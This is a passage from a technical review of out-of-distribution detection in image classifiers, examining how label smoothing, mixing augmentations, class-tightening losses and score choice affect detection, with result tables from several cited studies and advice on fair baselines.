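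But lost variation can't fully explain the poorer transfer. A penalty on the length of the logit vector preserved even more variation on validation images (0.314) than MaxSup did, but reached only 72.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues' out-of-distribution test uses corrupted photographs of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so it doesn't show whether MaxSup helps detect unknown classes.

### Mixed labels and modern training recipes

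Other common techniques also soften the labels. MixUp blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\,y_j$$

Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, so a picture that is 70% dog and 30% truck gets the target 70% "dog" and 30% "truck". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and splits the label according to the area each image covers. Unlike label smoothing, both methods change the image as well as the label, and the softened label describes what the image contains.

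Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 56 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they had been trained on ImageNet. They applied 21 detection scores to each and used eight OOD sets, ranging from similar classes to handwritten digits and synthetic images. The table shows AUROC averaged over all the scores and sets. The network labelled "ordinary" is a control from a series of adversarially trained networks, with the adversarial change to the images set to zero:

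| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 88.9 |
| RegMixup | 76.7 | 88.1 |
| SupCon | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| MixUp | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 74.3 |

The most accurate network in the table was the worst at detection, almost 15 points below ordinary training. Its training recipe, from the widely used TorchVision library, combines label smoothing with MixUp, CutMix, longer training and several other changes, so we can't attribute the result to smoothing alone. RegMixup, which trains on ordinary images alongside the mixed ones, lost less than a point. This suggests that mixing harms detection mainly when the mixed images replace the ordinary ones.

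Training for tight classes and then picking a score by habit risks poor detection, as SupCon's low average shows. This average doesn't contradict SupCon's good results with a nearest-neighbour score, because it includes many scores that depend on the output of the classification layer.

Across all 56 networks, the combination of training and score explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, while training alone explained 10% and the score alone 7%. Krumpl and colleagues found that MixUp, CutMix and the TorchVision recipe compressed the feature space and narrowed the range of the maximum logit, so known and unfamiliar images overlapped more. Detection worsened most for scores based on the network's output or on particular patterns of activation, and less for scores based on distances or on broader statistics of the features. Liu and Qin's decision-boundary score, for example, lost an average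 of only 2.2 points relative to the original ResNet-50.

In most of the networks, detectors separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified known images better than from misclassified ones, by an average of about 10 points. With MixUp or CutMix, this difference nearly disappeared. This resembles the effect of label smoothing, which makes confidence a poorer guide to whether the answer is right.

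Krumpl and colleagues recommend distance-based or statistical scores, such as KNN, for networks trained with heavy regularisation. An engineer who downloads a pretrained classifier should therefore check how it was trained before choosing a score, because its accuracy does not show whether training has weakened detection.

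## When tightening discards what detection needs

Label smoothing mainly harms a network's confidence estimates, so using a different score can repair some of the damage. But tightening can also remove information from the features that no score can recover, including what would have distinguished an unfamiliar input from a familiar one.

### A fox with a dog's muzzle

Suppose a network tells cats from dogs using two measurements, muzzle length and tail bushiness. Muzzle length averages −1 for cats and +1 for dogs. Tail bushiness averages 0 for both, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.2 within a class. A fox has a muzzle length of 1, like the average dog, and a tail bushiness of 2. Only tail bushiness distinguishes the fox from a dog, but it doesn't help the network tell cats from dogs.

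Let the feature be $z = (\text{muzzle},\ g \times \text{tail})$, where training chooses $g$. Cross-entropy gains nothing from the tail, and weight decay pushes $g$ towards zero. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues give a general linear version. The input is $x = y\,a + s$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the class, $a$ the direction that separates the classes and $s$ variation unrelated to the label. The feature is $Ax$, and training minimises

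$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-y\,w^{\top}Ax}\right)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert w\rVert^2 + \lVert A\rVert^2\right)$$

Any part of $A$ that responds to directions other than $a$ adds to the penalty without helping to predict the label, so the best $A$ ignores those directions. A novel input that differs from the training data only in those directions gets the same feature as a familiar input, however large the difference.

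A loss that pulls each dog's embedding towards the class mean adds to this pressure. In the example, the average squared distance to the mean is $0.04 + 0.04\,g^2$. The easiest way to reduce it is to lower $g$, because the classification loss preserves information about the muzzle but no part of the training objective preserves information about the tail.

| $g$ | Fox's distance from the average dog | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
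|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 98 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $g = 0.1$ the fox is no further from the average dog than many dogs are, so a nearest-neighbour detector would probably miss it. A Mahalanobis detector still catches it easily, because the variation among dogs' tails has shrunk by the same factor. This stops working at $g = 0.001$, because detectors add a small constant to the covariance so that they can invert it (here $10^{-5}$, as in Ray's detector), and that constant is now much larger than the variance in dogs' tails. At $g = 0$ the tail difference is gone, so there is nothing left to detect.

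### Less spread, fewer dimensions, more overlap

Shrinking the spread within a class does no harm in itself. If the network measured muzzles more precisely, so that the standard deviation among dogs fell from 0.2 to 0.1, an unknown animal with a muzzle of 0.5 would be five standard deviations from the average dog instead of two and a half.

Losing a dimension is more serious because no input can then move the feature in that direction, but the loss matters only if unfamiliar inputs differ from known ones there. Low variance among training images is weak evidence that a dimension is lost. Deep networks are nonlinear, so features that barely vary in one direction across training images may still vary in that direction for other images, as Haas and colleagues found when they compared house numbers with CIFAR-10 images. LogitNorm left little variance in several directions for its training classes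 and still improved far-OOD detection.

A detector misses the fox when the fox's feature overlaps with those of dogs. This can happen in a loose, high-dimensional feature space as well as in a collapsed one. The most direct sign that tightening can cause this overlap comes from an experiment by Haas and colleagues. They used collapse as the only training loss, and OOD images moved into the class clusters within 20 epochs.

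### Collapse across the layers of one network

Harun and colleagues compared successive layers of a VGG17 trained on ImageNet-100, measuring collapse by NC1, which is lower for tighter classes. Layers with more collapse were better at detection (correlation 0.77) but transferred less well to new classes (−0.60). Later layers differ from earlier ones in much more than collapse, so the detection correlation does not show whether a training method that tightened a given layer would improve detection.

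Their own method gives each task a separate layer. The encoder, whose features are for learning new classes, gets an entropy regulariser that keeps it from collapsing. Entropy here measures how spread out the features are, and it falls to minus infinity if every class shrinks to a point. The regulariser estimates it from the distance between each unit-length feature and its nearest neighbour in the batch:

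$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\ \min_{i\neq n}\lVert \bar z_n - \bar z_i\rVert$$

An image whose nearest neighbour is 0.5 away adds 0.7 to the sum, and one whose nearest neighbour is 0.01 away adds 4.6. The loss therefore mostly separates images that nearly coincide, even if both show dogs. This loss has a weight of 0.05 in the total loss.

The encoder feeds a two-layer projector whose weights form simplex ETFs and stay frozen, followed by L2 normalisation and an ordinary trainable classification layer. A simplex in the weights is not the same as a simplex of 100 class means, so whether the projector strengthens collapse has to be measured. Collapse was stronger with the frozen projector than with a trainable one (NC1 of 0.39 versus 0.50), and FPR95 was lower (65.1% versus 74.0%).

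The table shows averages over eight datasets, and detection uses the energy score. Transfer error is the error of a new classifier trained on the features to recognise those datasets' classes.

| Network | Features | NC1 | FPR95 | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Ordinary training | 0.77 | 94.9 | 49.5 |
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 87.6 | 41.9 |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.39 | 65.1 | 66.4 |
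| ResNet-18 | Ordinary training | 1.11 | 97.4 | 49.4 |
| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 86.2 | 47.7 |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 0.34 | 69.7 | 63.1 |
| Small vision transformer | Ordinary training | 2.47 | 90.2 | 52.7 |
| Small vision transformer | Encoder | 5.77 | 90.9 | 52.6 |
| Small vision transformer | Projector | 2.75 | 83.2 | 63.5 |

Within each network, the collapsed projector detects better than the encoder. Between training methods, the pattern breaks down. The VGG17 and ResNet-18 encoders are less collapsed than the ordinary networks but detect better, and so is the transformer's projector. The ablations on VGG17 are just as mixed:

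- Removing the entropy regulariser made the projector more collapsed (NC1 of 0.26) but raised FPR95 from 65.1% to 67.5%.
- A projector with one layer was slightly more collapsed than the one with two, and its FPR95 was 87.4%.
- Fixing the classification layer as a simplex ETF as well made FPR95 4.4 points worse.

The ordinary networks are a weak baseline, since random scores would give an FPR95 of 95%. Label smoothing may be part of the reason. Harun and colleagues used it at a strength of 0.1 in all their cross-entropy training because they wanted a collapsed projector, and earlier work had found that smoothing intensifies collapse. But smoothing can also weaken the energy score, and without a run that omits it, we can't tell whether it helped or hurt their detector.

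Some of the OOD sets also overlap with the training classes. ImageNet-100 has 19 dog breeds, including the Chihuahua and the boxer, which are also in the Oxford Pets test set. Even the best VGG17 accepted 76% of the pet images. It accepted 99% of the aircraft images, perhaps because one of the training classes is "wing".

### Center loss on CIFAR-10

Ray's experiment tightened one network directly. Center loss adds a penalty on the squared distance between each feature and a learned centre for its class:

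$$L_{\text{center}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert z_i - c_{y_i}\rVert^2$$

It has no term that spreads the centres. With a weight of 0.01, it raised the ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within them from 2.5 to 7.5. These are the AUROCs for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18:

| Training | Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-100, 50 classes | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With center loss | 93.40 | 91.63 | 89.55 | 99.80 | 93.66 |
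| Without | 93.11 | 93.72 | 90.79 | 100.00 | 94.83 |

The gap in average AUROC is 1.17 points, based on one training run of each version. Ray repeated only the version with center loss. Over five runs, its average AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.85 points and ranged from 92.09% to 94.48%, so the best run nearly matched the single run without center loss.

The final score also depends on some of the OOD data. A small network combines the Mahalanobis distance, the largest cosine to a class mean and the entropy of the predicted probabilities. It learns to do so from known images, 5,000 SVHN images and 2,000 images of noise. The SVHN test images are different ones, but the detector has still had practice on that kind of input. This probably matters little for the average, which was 93.77% when the small network trained on noise alone. (Ray describes this as a decline from 93.66%, but it is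 a slight rise.)

The evidence against center loss is stronger on CIFAR-100, the only test set that played no part in calibration. The five runs with center loss averaged 89.30%, with a standard deviation of 0.39. The result without it was almost four standard deviations higher, at 90.79%, but it comes from a single run. Both versions also used label smoothing, which itself tightens classes, so the experiment only tests the effect of tightening them further.

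Ray suggests that center loss compresses the space between classes and makes the covariance matrix nearly impossible to invert reliably. The tripled ratio is evidence against the first explanation, because the classes moved farther apart relative to their width. The second explanation is consistent with the fox example, in which the Mahalanobis distance fails once the variation in a useful direction falls below the added constant.

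### Class separation and transfer

More careful evidence that tightening discards information comes from transfer learning. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each of nine losses. They measured class separation as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

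where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between images of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ the average over all pairs. It is 0 if classes are no tighter than the whole dataset and 1 if each class is a single point. They then froze the networks and fitted a linear classifier to the features of eight other datasets. The last two columns give its accuracy on models of car and breeds of pet:

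| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | $R^2$ | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Normalised logits | 77.8 | 0.517 | 45.4 | 92.0 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

Across all nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and transfer accuracy was −0.93. The exception, Pets, is consistent with the explanation. Of its 37 breeds, 25 are ImageNet classes, so ImageNet training rewards keeping the details that distinguish them.

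Because losses differ in many ways, Kornblith and colleagues also varied the temperature of the cosine softmax alone. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6% but increased $R^2$ from 0.56 to 0.77 and lowered accuracy on cars from 45.1% to 25.7%. Validation accuracy therefore did not show that the features had lost much of what distinguishes one car from another.

These experiments don't measure detection. A network that placed every unfamiliar car at one point far from all the known classes would detect them perfectly, even though its features would be useless for transfer. The experiments show that tightening removes information about new classes, but they don't test whether it removes the information that distinguishes those classes from the known ones.

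### Training data with a single visual style

The loss of information is easier to see in datasets with a single visual style. For example, all images of stained colon tissue share a magnification, texture and range of colours, which make up their domain. Like the fox's tail, the domain does not help tell the known classes apart.

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They split the input into class features $x_y$ and independent domain features $x_d$, and assume that training minimises

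$$L = I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Keeping anything about $x_d$ in the feature $z$ increases the first term and does nothing for the second. The best feature that still predicts the label therefore has $I(x_d; z) = 0$. Cross-entropy training doesn't minimise this loss exactly, so the theorem describes a limit that real networks may only approach.

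They tested it on 11 single-style datasets, with some classes held back as unknowns. The results below are for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on images of colon tissue. FPR95 follows OpenOOD's definition, which counts known images wrongly flagged as unknown.

| Detector | Held-back tissue | Chest X-rays | MNIST | Textures | Average, eight outside sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
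| MSP | 59.1 | 3.3 | 38.2 | 96.1 | 53.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 40.8 | 16.7 | 27.7 | 13.2 | 12.5 |
| KNN | 40.0 | 12.4 | 26.7 | 17.8 | 13.2 |
| KNN on DINOv2 features | 67.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2 filter, then KNN | 41.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

(The paper's abstract gives 53% as the result on MNIST, but it is the average over all eight outside sets.)

A detector that must flag a quarter of the in-distribution tissue slides to catch handwritten digits is clearly failing to pick up an obvious difference between them. But the trained network is still some way from the theorem's limit. MSP and the Mahalanobis distance both use this network, and the Mahalanobis distance has an average error three quarters lower than MSP's, so most of the domain information survives somewhere in the features.

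The last row shows a practical remedy, a filter that uses DINOv2, a network pretrained on varied images. It flags an input if the distance to its 50th-nearest training feature is greater than the same distance for 99% of the training images. Inputs it doesn't flag go to the ordinary detector. DINOv2 alone is poor at recognising new kinds of tissue, so it cannot replace the trained classifier. The filter also depends on clean training data. On a set of rock photographs, a few odd images, such as one of a marble countertop, loosened the threshold so much that KNN's FPR95 on outside images fell only from 61.8% to 52.5%.

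*Beyond the Class Subspace* uses DINOv2 only during training. For each image, Yang and colleagues take the DINOv2 feature $u$ and remove the directions that separate the class means. The rest describes style and other variation within classes:

$$u_{\text{dom}} = (I - P_{\text{cls}})(u - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average feature and $P_{\text{cls}}$ projects onto the class directions. A small extra network $q$ must predict this remainder from the classifier's own feature $z$, so the classifier has to keep the information:

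$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\big(q(z),\, u_{\text{dom}}\big)\right]$$

After training, DINOv2 and the extra network are no longer needed. The table gives average FPR95 on eight single-style datasets, again with OpenOOD's definition:

| ResNet-50 training | Score | Outside images | Held-back classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Mahalanobis | 25.6 | 70.1 |
| Cross-entropy | KNN | 35.0 | 70.3 |
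| SupCon | Mahalanobis | 32.0 | 80.8 |
| SupCon | KNN | 44.4 | 64.7 |
| Teacher-guided | Mahalanobis | 13.9 | 59.1 |
| Teacher-guided | KNN | 22.7 | 68.4 |

Teacher-guided training nearly halved the Mahalanobis error on outside images and also helped with held-back classes. Accuracy improved on five of the eight datasets, and the only noticeable drop was 4.1 points, on yoga poses. The gains support the idea that the ordinary classifier had discarded useful information. They may also come partly from what DINOv2 learned about other kinds of images, which a classifier trained only on tissue slides could not learn, however loose its clusters.

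### Why the studies disagree

The choice of layer explains part of the disagreement. Harun and colleagues compared layers of one network, while Ray compared the same layers trained in two ways. A deeper layer can have tighter clusters and be more informative about the classes without one causing the other. Earlier layers can also retain information that the last layer loses. Kornblith and colleagues found that the features produced by their nine losses were similar through the first two thirds of the network and differed only after that. In Ray's detector, adding features from an earlier layer raised AUROC on SVHN from 89.9% to 91.6% but made almost no difference on CIFAR-100, where AUROC went from 89.7% to 89.6%.

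Harun and colleagues used energy scores and Ray mainly used the Mahalanobis distance, but this difference is a less convincing explanation than it first appears. If collapse generally ruined the Mahalanobis distance, the distance should do badly on the single-style datasets, most of which produce very collapsed features. But it was the best score there for outside images, with an average FPR95 of 25.6% compared with 52.7% for energy. It probably fails only when the useful variation becomes too small to estimate, as at $g = 0.001$ in the fox example.

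Spreading the classes apart may matter too. Center loss only tightens each class, while Harun and colleagues' projector also normalises the features, and CIDER also pushes its class prototypes apart. Spreading helps detect an animal whose muzzle is halfway between a cat's and a dog's. It cannot help detect the fox once the network has discarded the tail information, because the fox's features then move with the dogs' features.

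Whether tightening helps doesn't depend consistently on how far the unfamiliar images are from the training data, either. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, LogitNorm improved detection of far-OOD images but worsened detection of near ones. In contrast, SupCon with KNN on the single-style datasets improved detection of held-back classes but worsened detection of outside images. Both results make sense if detection depends on whether the features that mark an input as unfamiliar also help separate the known classes. The features a network needs to separate CIFAR-100's varied classes also respond to house numbers. Separating tissue types requires fine detail that may also reveal a new tissue, but it doesn't require features that identify an image as a tissue slide.

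### Three checks on a trained network

An engineer can look for this damage by training the same network with and without the tightening loss and comparing the features each version produces for held-out images from the known classes. The images should be held out because features that collapse on training images often don't collapse on new ones.

**Effective rank** estimates how many directions the features really use. If $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction, then

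$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log \hat\lambda_i\Big)$$

Two equally important directions give 2, and a 90%–10% split gives 1.4. A perfect simplex ETF of $C$ classes gives $C - 1$, so a value close to the number of classes means little remains besides the differences between classes. Yang and colleagues measured 5.2 for six classes of colon tissue and 308 for five classes of rock.

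Effective rank barely reflects directions with little variance. If nine of 512 directions share 99% of the variance and the other 503 share the remaining 1%, the effective rank is only 9.9, yet the Mahalanobis distance could still use all 512.

**Within-class variance** shows how much of the total spread lies inside classes:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{within}})}{\text{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{total}})}$$

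For unit-length features and equally large classes, this equals $1 - R^2$ in Kornblith and colleagues' measure. It was 0.009 for colon tissue and 0.895 for rocks.

By both measures, the colon network is extremely collapsed and the rock network hardly at all. Yet in *Domain Feature Collapse*, the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 on outside images was 12.5% for the colon network and 44.2% for the rock network. The rock dataset is tiny and its classifier much less accurate, so the comparison doesn't show that collapse helps, but it does show that neither measure can be used to distinguish good detectors from bad ones across datasets. A sharp drop in either measure after adding a tightening loss is a reason to run the third check.

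**Overlap of distances** measures the harm itself, and it needs some stand-in for the unknown inputs:

1. Hold back some classes and train on the rest, with and without the tightening loss.
2. Compute the detector's distance for new images of the known classes and for images of the held-back classes.
3. Find the distance that 95% of the known images fall within, and count the held-back images that fall within it too.
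4. Repeat with other classes held back, because results can vary a lot with the choice. Yang and colleagues used five different splits.
5. Add some images from an entirely different source, since held-back classes cannot reveal a lost domain.

If the overlap grows with tightening, an engineer can locate it by projecting each feature onto the subspace spanned by the differences between class means and measuring the length of the remainder. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, this remainder was larger on average for unfamiliar images in 38 of 40 splits, even with ordinary cross-entropy. If unfamiliar images stand out only in the remainder, cosines to the class prototypes will miss them, and a score that rescales each direction, such as the Mahalanobis distance, is a better choice. If they overlap with known images in both the projection and the remainder, changing the score is unlikely to help,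 and the engineer needs a weaker tightening loss, features from an earlier layer, or a second network trained on more varied images.

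## Testing against a well-tuned cross-entropy classifier

Any of these losses should be judged by how much better it does than a cross-entropy classifier tuned with the same care. A fair test changes only the loss. Both networks have the same backbone, train on the same number of images with the same augmentations, and get equal tuning on the same validation data. The tester trains each network several times from different random initializations and applies the same novelty scores to both.

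Published comparisons often break these rules. Sun and colleagues compared a SupCon network trained for 500 epochs with a cross-entropy network trained for 100. Ming and colleagues scored a cross-entropy baseline with MSP, although the energy score would have added 7 points of AUROC. In an older case, almost every paper using one Tiny ImageNet test had copied a baseline AUROC of 57.7%. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, traced that figure to a network trained for only 30 epochs. Their own simplest network, trained for 100 epochs, reached 68.9%.

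The choice of score can matter as much as the training. With MSP on CIFAR-10, replacing cross-entropy with Ding and colleagues' Extended LogitNorm raised near-OOD AUROC from 88.0% to 92.4%. (The paper prints 92.9%, but its two test sets average 92.4%.) KNN on the cross-entropy network reaches 90.6%, so an engineer already using KNN would gain 1.8 points, not 4.4. Using the same score for both networks isolates the effect of the loss, while giving each its best score, chosen on validation data, shows whether the loss is worth adopting.

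### OpenOOD v1.5

OpenOOD v1.5, from 2023, is the broadest comparison under common rules. Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, three times per method. They used a method's official settings when they could.

Unlike some earlier researchers, who chose their settings on the same OOD images they used for testing, Zhang and colleagues kept tuning data separate from test data. They tuned on a small set of known images and on unknown classes that don't appear in the test, such as 20 held-out Tiny ImageNet classes for the CIFAR networks. They also removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

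The table gives AUROC. The last column is the best result from any score applied to an ordinary cross-entropy network:

| Test | CIDER | LogitNorm | Cross-entropy, MSP | Cross-entropy, best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 90.7 | 92.3 | 88.0 | 90.6 (KNN) |
| CIFAR-10, far | 94.7 | 96.7 | 90.7 | 93.5 (ViM) |
| CIFAR-100, near | 73.1 | 78.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 (maximum logit) |
| CIFAR-100, far | 80.5 | 81.5 | 77.8 | 82.9 (relative Mahalanobis) |
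| ImageNet, near | 69.0 | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.2 (ASH) |
| ImageNet, far | 92.2 | 91.5 | 85.2 | 95.7 (ASH) |

ViM combines the logits with the part of a feature that lies outside the main directions of the training features. The relative Mahalanobis distance corrects the standard Mahalanobis distance using a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest.

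CIDER beat MSP on all three far-OOD tests and on near-OOD for CIFAR-10, but it was about 7 points worse on near-OOD for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It clearly beat the best cross-entropy score only on far-OOD for CIFAR-10.

The last column overstates cross-entropy's performance, because it shows the best of about 20 scores, chosen after the test. Comparing the two losses with KNN is fairer, since CIDER uses that score too. In these tests, switching from cross-entropy to CIDER with KNN changed AUROC by about 2 points at most, and sometimes lowered it. The changes were +0.1 and +1.8 points on near- and far-OOD for CIFAR-10, −1.9 on far-OOD for CIFAR-100, and −2.1 and +2.0 on near- and far-OOD for ImageNet.

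NPOS, which trains on artificial outliers, lost less on CIFAR-100, with a near-OOD AUROC of 78.4%. Its far-OOD AUROC on the 200-class subset of ImageNet was 94.5%, slightly above ASH's 93.9%. ARPL learns a "reciprocal point" for each class to represent everything outside it, and training pushes the class away from that point. On ImageNet, ARPL was within 0.3 points of MSP for both near-OOD and far-OOD, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 70.7%, compared with 77.3% for cross-entropy.

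Better data augmentation improved near-OOD detection on ImageNet more than any of these losses did. AugMix, which blends each training image with altered copies of itself, raised ASH's AUROC from 78.2% to 82.2% and increased accuracy by 1.5 points.

### What a defender of CIDER can say

The ImageNet result is the weakest evidence against CIDER. For methods without an official ImageNet model, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a cross-entropy network for 30 epochs at a low learning rate, and they ran the ImageNet experiments only once. Ming and colleagues had used at most 100 ImageNet classes, so CIDER's ImageNet score probably comes from this kind of fine-tuning. That may not be enough training to rearrange 1,000 classes, and CIDER's usual 128-dimensional head cannot keep that many prototypes at right angles to one another in any case.

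The larger network and 500 epochs used in CIDER's own CIFAR-100 experiments explain little of the difference in results. On OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, the published CIDER model that Kasarla and colleagues scored was still 4.9 points below MSP on a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs. A stronger defense of CIDER is that AUROC is the wrong measure, because its gains in the original experiments were much larger in FPR95.

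Later retests gave mixed results. *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024) tested CIDER on ImageNet-100 and found an average AUROC of 93.5% over three OOD sets. On the cross-entropy network, MSP reached 88.8% and SCALE, the best scoring method, reached 92.4%. Most of CIDER's lead over MSP came from Textures, where it scored 96.2% against 83.5%, while the two were level on iNaturalist.

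CIDER did badly on fine-grained classes. When the known classes were some models of aircraft or car and the unknown ones were other models, its AUROC was 54% on both datasets, compared with 80.5% and 87.1% for MSP. A result so close to chance may mean that training failed at these settings. But NPOS and LogitNorm also did worse than MSP on both datasets, and a new aircraft model resembles the known ones, much as the fox resembles the dogs.

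For near-OOD inputs on CIFAR-100, the 2026 comparison of training objectives likewise favoured cross-entropy over a prototype loss.

### Improving the baseline instead of the loss

Vaze and colleagues tried the opposite approach to open-set recognition. They kept cross-entropy and improved the classifier with ordinary tricks. In their hardest standard test, a small network learns 20 Tiny ImageNet classes and has to reject images from the other 180. The table shows the effect of successive changes, averaged over five choices of known classes:

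| Change | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, random crops, MSP | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| Maximum logit instead of MSP | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| 200 epochs, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| Stronger augmentation (RandAugment) | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| 600 epochs, with restarts | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Learning-rate warm-up | 82.5 | 78.4 |
| Label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 85.3 | 84.0 |

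Even without the ensemble, the improved baseline beat the best published result on this test, which was 79.3%. ARPL with generated "confusing" examples had scored 78.2%, and it rose to 82.5% when Vaze and colleagues retrained it with similar improvements. Across six standard tests, the improved versions of ARPL and the baseline differed by an average of 0.03 points. Most of ARPL's published lead over cross-entropy had come from comparing it with a badly trained network.

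They then built harder tests from fine-grained datasets, using labelled attributes such as bill shape to find unknown classes that resemble the known ones. The baseline and ARPL both used a ResNet-50 pretrained on unlabelled photographs of places. On the harder bird species, the baseline reached an AUROC of 79.3% and ARPL 75.5%. On ImageNet, ARPL led by about a point. The similarity of the unknown classes to the known ones mattered far more than the number of unknown classes. The harder ImageNet classes lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen unknown classes lowered it by only 0.6 points.

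Label smoothing gave the largest single gain in the later steps, 4.6 points, which seems to contradict the evidence that it harms detection. But Vaze and colleagues chose its strength by accuracy on known classes, which led them to use zero on every standard dataset except Tiny ImageNet, where they used 0.9. With 20 classes, that sets the target for the correct class at only 14.5%, against 4.5% for each of the others. In that one test, accuracy also rose by 1.7 points. Perhaps the network was overfitting its few classes and needed strong regularisation of any kind.

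The maximum logit beat MSP by 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 without smoothing, and by 0.3 points on Tiny ImageNet with smoothing. This fits the earlier account of how smoothing weakens logit scores.

### Accuracy as a guide to detection

Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC on unknown ones. That figure pools several datasets, and an easy dataset such as MNIST gives high values of both with any method. But the correlation was also high within single datasets. It was 0.93 across the changes to the Tiny ImageNet recipe and at least 0.99 across ResNets of different sizes on ImageNet. Across different architectures on ImageNet, it was 0.88 for the harder unknown classes and 0.63 for the easier ones.

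The pattern does not hold for highly tuned networks. Among the 56 ImageNet ResNet-50s that Krumpl and colleagues compared, average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the ordinary baseline of 76.2% (rank correlation 0.38), but above it AUROC fell slightly as accuracy increased (−0.08). Many of the networks below the baseline were trained adversarially, and several above it used heavy regularisation such as CutMix, so differences in accuracy partly reflect differences in training method.

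Some of the correlation is simple arithmetic. If a share $a$ of the known test images is classified correctly, then

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two terms compare the unknown images with correctly and incorrectly classified known ones. For MSP, Krumpl and colleagues measured averages of 90.7% and 67.7%. With those values fixed, each extra point of accuracy adds 0.23 points of AUROC, because fewer known images look doubtful. For KNN the two values were 89.1% and 84.0%, so a point of accuracy adds only 0.05.

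This matters when a new loss also changes accuracy. If the loss raises accuracy by 4 points, the AUROC of MSP should rise by almost a point even if the network gets no better at telling unknown images from those it classifies correctly. If the same gap applied to the Tiny ImageNet recipe, a 20-point rise in accuracy would account for under 5 of the 14 points gained in AUROC. The rest would have to come from better separation of unknown images from correctly classified images, misclassified ones, or both.

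### Matching the score to the network

A baseline also needs a score that suits it. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on two main architectures, a VGG-13 trained from scratch and a vision transformer fine-tuned from pretrained weights, with five random seeds for each kind of training. The VGG-13 had three versions: one trained with ordinary cross-entropy and a separate confidence estimate, one that learns when to use a hint about the label, and one that can abstain for a penalty.

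They counted only correctly classified known images, which removes accuracy's direct effect on the calculation. They then used rank tests to find groups of scores that were statistically tied for first place.

On the VGG-13, the energy score and maximum logit did best on near-OOD inputs. Scores based on distances to class means or decision boundaries became more competitive as the unknown images grew less similar to the training data. On the transformer, most of the best scores measure what remains of a feature after projecting it onto the main directions of the training data. The VGG-13 was also much closer to neural collapse, and across networks the degree of collapse correlated with the ranking of the scores (0.37 to 0.70, depending on the training).

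The study did not test supervised contrastive or prototype losses, so it doesn't show whether CIDER beats cross-entropy. It does suggest that comparing networks under one fixed score may favour whichever network has the geometry that score depends on. A loss that tightens classes would probably most help the scores based on class means and boundaries.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also trained a model to recommend scores using only eight measures of collapse. When the model was trained on the VGG-13 networks and tested on ResNet-18s, its shortlists cut the loss from not knowing the best score by 55% to 80%, compared with always using the strongest single score. But on 47 ImageNet networks, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well. An engineer with a new network therefore still needs some unknown images for validation.

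Pretrained networks raise the bar for a specialised loss, because a change of score costs no training. *Representation Trajectories Matters* tested published ImageNet networks on OpenOOD's five test sets. These are some of the AUROCs from *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026):

| Network | MSP | KNN | Mahalanobis, normalised features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.9 | 84.4 | 86.7 |
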